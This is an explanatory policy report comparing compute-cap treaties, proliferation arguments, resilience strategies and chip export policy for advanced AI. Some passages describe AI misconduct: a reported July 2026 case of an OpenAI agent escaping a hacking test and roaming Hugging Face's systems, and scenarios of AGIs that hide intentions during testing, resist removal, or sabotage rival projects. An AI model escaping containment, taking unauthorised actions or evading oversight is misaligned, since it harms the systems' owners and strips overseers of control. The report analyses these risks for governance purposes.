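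*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a slightly earlier draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits on training and clusters, but puts a new International Superintelligence Agency in charge of them. The agency's council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority could lower a limit, which would make it easier to keep up with new methods. But other countries could outvote the United States and China, even on inspections of American and Chinese sites, which might put both of them off joining. The two-country council looks more acceptable to the governments whose participation matters most.

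Under both drafts, if sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility that was developing superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues' draft would let a member withdraw with a year's notice, but the member would have to give up its large clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal may fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

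### How later advances could weaken the agreement

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in capabilities or methods could make it less effective. Their main concern was that the plan relied on training taking a great deal of compute. They saw early signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which do better when they use more computing to answer a question. Delay would also allow more chips to spread around the world and give states time to build secret data centres.

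By Scher and colleagues' own figures, the limit loosens quickly. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, then by August 2026 a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 with about 10²⁴ FLOP. They meant the limit to be below the state of the art of August 2025. A treaty that adopted the same number now would permit models at about that level, even without better fine-tuning. Negotiators would have to choose a lower number to get the protection Scher and colleagues intended, and they would have to lower the cluster limit with it.

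Scher and colleagues admit that the plan has other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. This argument is persuasive if an aligned superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about the surveillance.

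MIRI says the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggests starting with smaller steps. The two countries would first track their own chips, then notify each other of major training runs, then test inspection methods together, and only then agree on binding limits. Most of these steps would be useful even if the cap never followed, but the longer they take, the stricter the limits need to be.

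### Other proposals and existing laws

The idea of a cap predates the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a simpler ban on AI above an agreed amount of compute, with an enforcement agency to be negotiated. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a treaty with licences for large training runs. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit the compute used to run models as well as to train them. Chips could enforce these limits through renewable licences like those Sastry and colleagues describe, with each licence covering a set amount of computing.

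US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. The department could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

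| Proposal or law | Threshold | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Can it be lowered as efficiency improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²², registration above 16 H100-equivalents | All member states | The United States and China, with a technical body | Yes, if neither country objects |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Same limits | All member states | A new international agency | Yes, by majority vote of the council |
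| *A Narrow Path* | Licences for large training runs | Developers in all member states | National regulators and an international body | Yes, by the regulators |
| Aguirre's caps (Keep the Future Human) | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and a limit on running models | Developers worldwide | Licensing authorities, through the chips | Yes, by licensing fewer operations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Defined by capability | Any person or company under US law | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence | The capability test would not need to change |
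| S. 2938 (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Developers of advanced AI in US commerce | US Department of Energy | Yes, with the approval of Congress |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies offering models in the EU | European Commission | Yes, by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Safety and reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models | California's attorney general | Only if the legislature amends the law |

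The two laws in force do not ban any training run. A developer could exceed the MIRI limit several times over without reaching either law's threshold. The laws do show that legislators can plan for better methods. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, without a new law. Governments can probably grant that flexibility more easily when crossing the threshold means extra paperwork and testing. They would be more reluctant to let an outside body change the limit above which their companies may not train a model at all.

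The proposed bans set training compute thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, so the right threshold is unknown.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this problem by defining prohibited systems by their capabilities. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI as well as superintelligence. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Either kind of system would be illegal whether it cost a billion dollars to train or a thousand. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

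Regulators can test a capability only once a model has it. The bill partly addresses this problem by pausing advanced development until the new department has written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason objects that this would outlaw existing systems, since the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research. This is a fair reading of the text, though a supporter of an immediate halt might welcome the result.

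A capability test also doesn't help inspectors find a secret project, because they can look for chips, buildings and power lines but cannot see from outside how capable a model is. A durable cap probably needs both compute limits and capability tests. The MIRI draft combines them to some extent, because its technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits should be lowered.

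The American bill would bind only people and companies under American law, although it would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*). The week the sponsors unveiled it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it. Such a law would be closer to MIRI's restrictions on research than to its cap on training.

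## The case that every such regime expires

Chip tracking and training caps both depend on AGI staying expensive enough to police. Some writers think it will not, and that even a well-run regime will therefore eventually expire. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022). He wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" (chips such as the H100) and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

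### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the proliferation argument runs as follows:

1. The fixed-capability cost of AGI keeps falling.
2. As it falls, more actors can afford to build AGI.
3. A control regime has to stop all of them, and one failure may be enough for a catastrophe.
4. Controls therefore only buy time, and something else has to end the danger.
5. Only a powerful aligned AI can end it, by stopping everyone else from building an unsafe one.

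Many people accept that controls only buy time without accepting that an aligned AI has to take over from them.

### Whether the cost keeps falling, and how far

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Costs fall because people do research and share it, so a regime could in principle slow the fall. Felix Choussat makes a similar point in the LessWrong essay *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* (2025), noting that the leading companies now publish very little about their methods.

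Slowing research by limiting chips alone looks difficult. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and suggests combining caps with legal restrictions. Developers who are behind can also use less compute by copying stronger models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable capabilities for much less. If outsiders can use the first AGI, it may therefore make the next one cheaper to train.

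Governments that lose the ability to restrain AI would also find it hard to regain. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) sorts the ways they could lose it by how easily they could reverse each one. A state that refuses inspections may later accept them, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that someone has learned to fool. But Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants to preserve the option of a treaty, rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

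But falling costs only lead to proliferation if they fall far enough. In Choussat's model, better hardware eventually cuts the cost of training a given AI by a factor of about 250 and better algorithms cut it by about 10,000, or about 2.5 million combined. Choussat starts from an estimate that an AI as good as human scientists would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train, and expects the cost to fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the 2030s.

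These figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose a $5,000 chip from 2023, the price Choussat uses, does 10¹⁵ operations per second continuously for three years. That is about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, so 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about $5 quadrillion. Dividing that by 2.5 million leaves about $2 billion, which few besides governments and large companies could pay. But Choussat calls 10³⁵ an upper bound and expects better methods to need far less. So the argument depends on how little computing AGI turns out to need, as well as on the cost continuing to fall.

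### From more capable actors to a catastrophe

Not everyone who can afford AGI will try to build it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and the gap widens between their number and the number the regime will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if no government relaxes them.

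Export controls raise the cost of training AGI, but in this model that deters only actors who were close to undecided. A rich and determined actor will still go ahead. Whether the regime eventually fails depends partly on how quickly enforcement costs rise with the number of actors. A regime that can monitor a thousand companies almost as cheaply as ten would last much longer than one that needs a team of inspectors for each company.

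A regime that is good enough to stop a handful of projects may still fail against a thousand. Suppose the authorities have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. They then have a 99.5% chance of stopping all of five attempts, but only a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a conviction may deter other groups, while a flaw in the monitoring could let dozens through at once.

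More developers also means more places to steal a model from. Choussat imagines a law-abiding startup in 2035 that raises $110 million to train an AI biologist for drug discovery. Hackers steal an executive's login, copy the model and sell it, and eventually a buyer publishes it. Something like that last step happened in 2023, when Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only and within a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so even a government that catches an illegal project cannot be sure the model is gone.

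The claim that one failure may be enough is less certain. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an earlier essay by Choussat, argues that even human-level assistance could help terrorists acquire biological or chemical weapons, in which case the AI would not need to be superintelligent or escape anyone's control. But a small group with its first AGI would face governments and companies with much stronger systems, because of the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

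Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about alignment, doubts that this would keep people safe for long. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd supposes that alignment works and AGIs reliably follow their owners' orders. Any owner could then tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The most ruthless owner is the most likely to attack first. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

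If Herd is right, alignment alone does not remove the danger of proliferation, because an obedient AGI can still be used by someone who wants to do harm. But the scenario depends on attack being much easier than defence. If a stronger AGI can find hidden projects and protect likely targets, a small attacker who starts late is unlikely to succeed.

### How the United States lost control of cryptography

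Choussat compares AI to cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. For about thirty years before the late 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography. Serious work took special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000, or about $1 million in today's money, for each of its Bombe codebreaking machines. When IBM developed new ciphers in the 1960s and 1970s, the government could still limit them to important users such as the armed forces and banks.

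Then academic researchers discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate in secret without first agreeing on a key. Government agencies had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but the academics insisted on publishing. The government fought them in the courts and through export rules for about two decades.

The RSA algorithm for strong encryption was published in the late 1970s, but consumers did not have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s, a delay that almost bankrupted the company selling it. Home computers then became fast enough to encrypt anything easily, and people spread the software across borders over the internet. By about 2000 the government had completely lost control of strong encryption.

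One important weakness of the comparison is that encryption is mainly defensive, and banks, shops and ordinary citizens all benefited from it. The government was trying to withhold something that made most people safer, and would have had a much better case for controlling a technology that mainly helped attackers. Choussat accepts this, and says that losing control of such a technology in the same way would have been a national security disaster. The government might have tried harder to control it, but home computers would still have been just as fast.

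The comparison with encryption is also weak because encryption needs very little hardware. Once computers were cheap, anyone could encrypt a message at home, whereas training a frontier model still occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Compute controls also restrict hardware directly, while the government tried to restrict encryption algorithms as the public freely bought computers. RSA was published a decade or more before it came into everyday use, which suggests that a shortage of hardware can delay a technology long after the knowledge is public.

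Herd draws a similar distinction in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025). Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missiles and failed with cryptography. Herd expects AGI to be harder to control if it needs little compute. Cryptography is therefore a good guide to what would happen if people could train AGI on home computers, but a poor guide to when, or whether, they will be able to.

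### Tightening the controls as costs fall

The most direct reply is that a regime can tighten as training gets cheaper. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international AI organisation that would lower its compute threshold over time while investing in safety research. Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, proposes a worldwide ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

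Yudkowsky's two positions are more compatible than they first appear. *AGI Ruin* says that restraint fails unless hardware and software progress stop everywhere, and MIRI later proposed treaties meant to meet that condition by restricting research and chip design as well as training.

Barnett describes how governments might tighten controls once a small cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. They would lower the cluster size at which owners must register, or limit the memory of unregistered clusters. If developers learned to join many small clusters together, internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between them. But Barnett concedes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model.

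Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, which is the rate MIRI used, a capability that needs MIRI's limit of 16 chips today would need less than one chip within three years. At the fast end, this would take about eight months. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need research restrictions, like those in MIRI's treaty, to restrain AI for more than a few months.

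Governments would eventually have to decide whether to extend controls to ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues want controls to cover only specialised AI chips, and accept that dangerous capabilities will therefore be increasingly achievable on "ungovernable" hardware. Limiting controls this way would make the regime tolerable to live under but would also cause it to expire.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett considers what it would take to sustain a pause. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban raised the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms are even harder to stop, because they often come from small experiments and published ideas. To prevent them, the authorities would have to police what people normally regard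 as free speech. Barnett tentatively concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

The essay illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of how a government might stop people from using cheap technologies of mass destruction. In the scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the recordings and can send a drone or police unit. Matthew Barnett worries that the effects of such a regime would outlast it, as East Germany's political culture outlasted communist rule.

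This objection is strong against a permanent ban and weaker against one that lasts ten or twenty years. The calculation about hardware assumes that chip makers keep improving their products during the ban, which MIRI's draft would forbid. Monitoring could also expand well beyond data centres without reaching every home. A rule that covered university server rooms, for example, would inconvenience researchers, but most people would never notice it. The worst surveillance becomes necessary only if dangerous training can be done on machines that ordinary people own.

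### Why an aligned AI would have to do the stopping

If controls do expire, Yudkowsky's answer in *AGI Ruin* is that whoever builds the first aligned AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. The standard example is burning all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky does not advocate this, and uses it only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. A weaker and safer AI would not be enough, because any AI able to stop every project on Earth is powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky also argues that if people could stop the other developers without such an AI, they could do it now. They can't, because those developers are about as powerful as they are and do not want to stop.

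The conclusion depends mainly on this last step. Choussat agrees that costs will fall and that export controls are temporary, but wants governments to do the enforcing, perhaps through an American and Chinese coalition that denies superintelligence to everyone else. Sytsma expects controls on models to weaken and would rather control what people need to cause harm with an AI capability. Matthew Barnett agrees that long bans break down and takes this as a reason not to attempt one, partly because AI may well be benign.

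So the argument needs a separate reason to think that no human institution can do the job. *AGI Ruin* gives a largely political one, that the leaders of some large AI developers openly dismissed talk of safety. That was a fair description of 2022, but concluding that no institution can succeed requires a forecast of what governments and companies will agree to, which is much less certain than the claim that training gets cheaper. Within a year, Yudkowsky was asking for a treaty, though the *Time* article compares its adoption to a miracle.

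An aligned AI would also face much of the enforcement problem. If it destroyed every GPU, people would still know how to make more. Herd expects the first AGIs to be too weak for anything that drastic. They might sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, but this could fail or escalate into nuclear war. A reader of Herd's 2024 essay objected that if the first attacker wins, a well-meaning first mover could win too. Herd replied that the attempt could succeed and still be very bloody, but later added that the first groups with AGI would probably try it.

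Herd would prefer that the first governments with AGI declare a worldwide moratorium and use their AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible. These AGIs might watch for violations through encrypted systems that preserve some privacy, though Herd is not sure this is possible. AI surveillance could be cheaper and perhaps less intrusive than surveillance by Bostrom's officers. But if ordinary computers can train AGI, someone or something still has to watch them, and whoever controls the AI that does so has enormous power.

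### What the extra time is for

Most defenders of a treaty also regard it as temporary. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and he wants the moratorium to last until researchers have done it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. Peter Barnett aims more modestly to keep restraint possible in case governments later want it.

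They disagree with the proliferation side about what should happen before the controls fail. MIRI wants people to use the time for alignment research. Herd would move sooner to build an AGI that obeys its owners, use it to enforce a moratorium, and then work on giving AI good values of its own. Choussat thinks a delay is worth little unless governments use it to build lasting enforcement. Matthew Barnett expects each extra year of a pause to bring less benefit than the one before. He also doubts that any amount of research will let developers prove a system safe, which would leave governments extending the pause by default.

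These plans need very different amounts of time. A ten-year regime might last long enough for the United States and China to negotiate a lasting agreement, or for a careful project to build the obedient AGI that Herd has in mind, but it would end twenty years too early for the research programme that Yudkowsky described.

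## The case for relying on defences or market access instead of denial

Some people who expect controls to expire would accept that dangerous capabilities will spread. They would delay the spread a little and use the time to make society harder to attack, rather than have an aligned AI replace the controls. A separate group wants the United States to sell more AI chips to China, because sales might keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology while strict controls push them to build substitutes. The two groups reject denial for unrelated reasons, so it is easy to agree with only one of them.

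### Preparing for capabilities to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that capable AI could help terrorists hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Toner disagrees about the remedy, because keeping a given ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, from terrorists gets harder as its cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

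Toner would instead make the most of the "adaptation buffer", the interval between a capability's first appearance, or the first clear forecast of it, and its wide availability. Like the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, it gives defenders time to prepare. They can train the staff of power and water companies, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, or stockpile protective equipment. Keeping new models private for a year or two lengthens the buffer, as does better forecasting. Toner therefore supports modest delays, and thinks export controls could usefully limit how many groups can build the largest clusters. She objects to a regime that tries to keep a capability from terrorists indefinitely.

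Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish between changing which AI capabilities exist or who has them, and adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation can work at three points. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access to its files. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, make it less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files, and reduce the damage by planting false documents among the real ones.

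Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most nonproliferation measures make society less safe in the long run. A regime that relies on keeping AI in few hands can fail suddenly if somebody leaks a model or a rival learns to train one, and by then people may have neglected other protections. It also concentrates the market. If thousands of products use the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Windows.

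Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model that refuses all misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would therefore put the main protections where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers, and at the companies that sell the materials for making pathogens.

Their best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years. Defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do, and the tools became a standard part of defence. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that such transitions were not painless, and that 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping sites. The precedent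 is less reassuring for biology, since a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update. They reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to get without restricting AI.

### Patching software before attackers have the same tools

Cybersecurity is the best test of this approach so far, because researchers have measured the buffer and defenders have tried to use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched closed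 models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the network attacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) gives that figure for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may not be steadily closing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind in general abilities when they came out.

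These months depend on publishing decisions as well as training costs. The developers of the leading open-weight models have a great deal of hardware, and they give away what they train. A developer can also deliberately publish a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, this lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor, released about three months earlier, had scored 33.3%, so removing the material undid only a small part of the gain.

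Anthropic tried to use the buffer in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding software flaws, so the company first gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that the model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 turned out to be real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

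So a buffer of several months may be long enough to find flaws but too short to fix them. Aspen Digital also cites data showing that attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average, while organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully fix flaws that the US government lists as under attack. More engineers to check and install fixes would probably help more at this point than another model that finds flaws.

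A case from December 2026 went better. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and were moving their own systems to newer encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their own move to newer encryption.

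Defenders had two advantages here. The companies looked for weaknesses before releasing the models, so the buffer started early. A replacement also already existed, because governments had been preparing for quantum computers. Even so, the two companies expect their own migration to last into the first half of 2027, and a hospital or a small town will probably need longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, which makes preparation urgent. Some governments seem to agree. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards to act within months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

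But preparation is also politically difficult. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience, and blame its general difficulty in making policy. Resilience is easier to start than MIRI's treaty, which requires two governments to agree to something very hard, but it is harder to finish because it depends on thousands of organisations doing fairly ordinary things.

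### Whether the same defences would work against AGI

Most of these proposals assume a human attacker using an AI tool. If AGI itself is the danger, the defences have to work against a system that may pursue its own goals, look for gaps in the defences and copy itself to other computers.

Toner says that the argument about buffers does not cover machines more capable than people. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but they have never lived with such machines. Toner is also pessimistic about adaptation if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

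Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to losing control of AI, but their example is gradual. Companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better. The suggested defences include limits on automation in high-stakes fields, human review of important decisions, and powers to remove an AI that decides badly. These could work well while institutions still choose how much authority to give up. They would do little about an AGI that resists removal, or one that a careless company runs on its own servers.

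In the fullest reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strong cybersecurity and well-protected infrastructure limit what any hostile system can do, whether or not a person directs it. They also expect organisations to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and to drop it if it behaves badly. They regard the possibility that an AI would hide its intentions during these tests as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is above zero.

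A case from July 2026 gives this reply some support. According to Aspen Digital, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking skills and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker directing it. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. Ordinary defences were relevant to a misbehaving AI, and the open model was useful to the victim. But the agent had already taken thousands of unauthorised actions, and it was much weaker than a superintelligence would be.

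The reply is least convincing about the actors that worry supporters of the proliferation argument. Careful organisations may test an AGI for years before trusting it, but the fiftieth group to build one may not, and everyone else would face the consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it. If the careless group's AGI is more capable than human security teams, defenders will need an AGI they can trust. That restores much of the proliferation argument, though the aligned AI would block attacks instead of shutting down other projects.

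Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this difficulty. They write that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that some measures they favour, including open model releases, could make it harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments could reverse most of the other measures if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected, but they could not recall a published model.

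### Selling chips to keep rivals dependent

Supporters of market access argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may train a smaller model, but may also buy from Huawei, which then gains revenue and experience with demanding customers. If the company can buy from Nvidia, it has less reason to switch, and the US government keeps the option of cutting off supplies later.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) estimates that the controls cost American and allied chip firms hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. It also argues that treating AI as a contest with China has blocked an international safety regime.

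In December 2025, President Trump announced that his administration would license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but well behind the company's best. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the decision. It argues that strict controls cut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. The controls also seem to achieve little, since Chinese companies have built strong models anyway, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which relied entirely on Chinese chips.

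The Chinese government's response weakens the claim that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Brookings reports that Beijing approved some imports of the chips, with limits meant to keep the country moving towards self-reliance. If Beijing buys American chips only to fill gaps while its own industry grows, sales may slow the development of Chinese substitutes a little without preventing it. Any threat to cut off supplies also gives buyers another reason to find a different supplier.

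### Whether AI progress has reached a plateau

The Brookings case also rests on a forecast. The commentary accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it, but says that scaling up models seems to have reached its limits, with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs.

The commentary was published in February 2026, and the evidence since then contradicts it. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. The weaknesses in cryptography and METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic followed within the year. AI progress has not plateaued, so the commentary's own reasoning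 now favours stricter controls more than it did.

This does not prove that superintelligence is imminent or resolve the doubts about the controls' effectiveness. GLM-5.2 was only months behind the frontier despite the controls. Moonshot's success is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American hardware, because Constantin reports that the White House has accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

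If AGI itself is the danger, selling more chips adds to the hardware that somebody could use to build it, and a larger market share for Nvidia doesn't protect against that. Chinese dependence on American-designed chips could still have some value for safety, because those chips could carry the location checks or renewable licences that Sastry and colleagues describe, whereas Washington has no say over what Huawei builds into its chips. But the United States would have to make those features a condition of sale, and Chinese buyers would have to accept them even though they could buy domestic chips instead.

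## How fast the cost of training a given capability falls

The time gained from chip tracking, training caps and adaptation buffers depends largely on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published figures for language models imply that it falls by a factor of about 1.5 to 60 a year. If governments capped training runs at a thousandth of the compute needed to train AGI, the compute needed would fall to the cap in about 17 years at the slowest of these rates and in less than two at the fastest.

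### How researchers measure it

A training method that reaches the same test score with a third of the FLOP has a compute efficiency gain of three. Researchers often multiply this gain by the compute a developer used and call the result effective compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by last year's standard.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of estimating the annual gain. One is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute used to reach it falls from model to model. The data are thin because companies often keep their training compute secret, and a test stops being informative once most models score near the top. With so little data, an unusual pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed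 about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates the performance of many AI systems to their training compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Much of the policy debate still uses this rate. Egan's eight-month halving time and the threefold annual fall in MIRI's treaty proposal are almost the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

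The threefold figure is less reliable than its popularity suggests. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate much faster or much slower, perhaps as low as a ninth of the original. An Epoch AI essay by someone who helped write the 2024 study calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

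Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale, so that researchers can compare models with no tests in common. Its main method estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. As a check, the paper also examines models that matched an earlier frontier model with less compute. This gives annual reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes the check as quite unreliable because so few models qualify.

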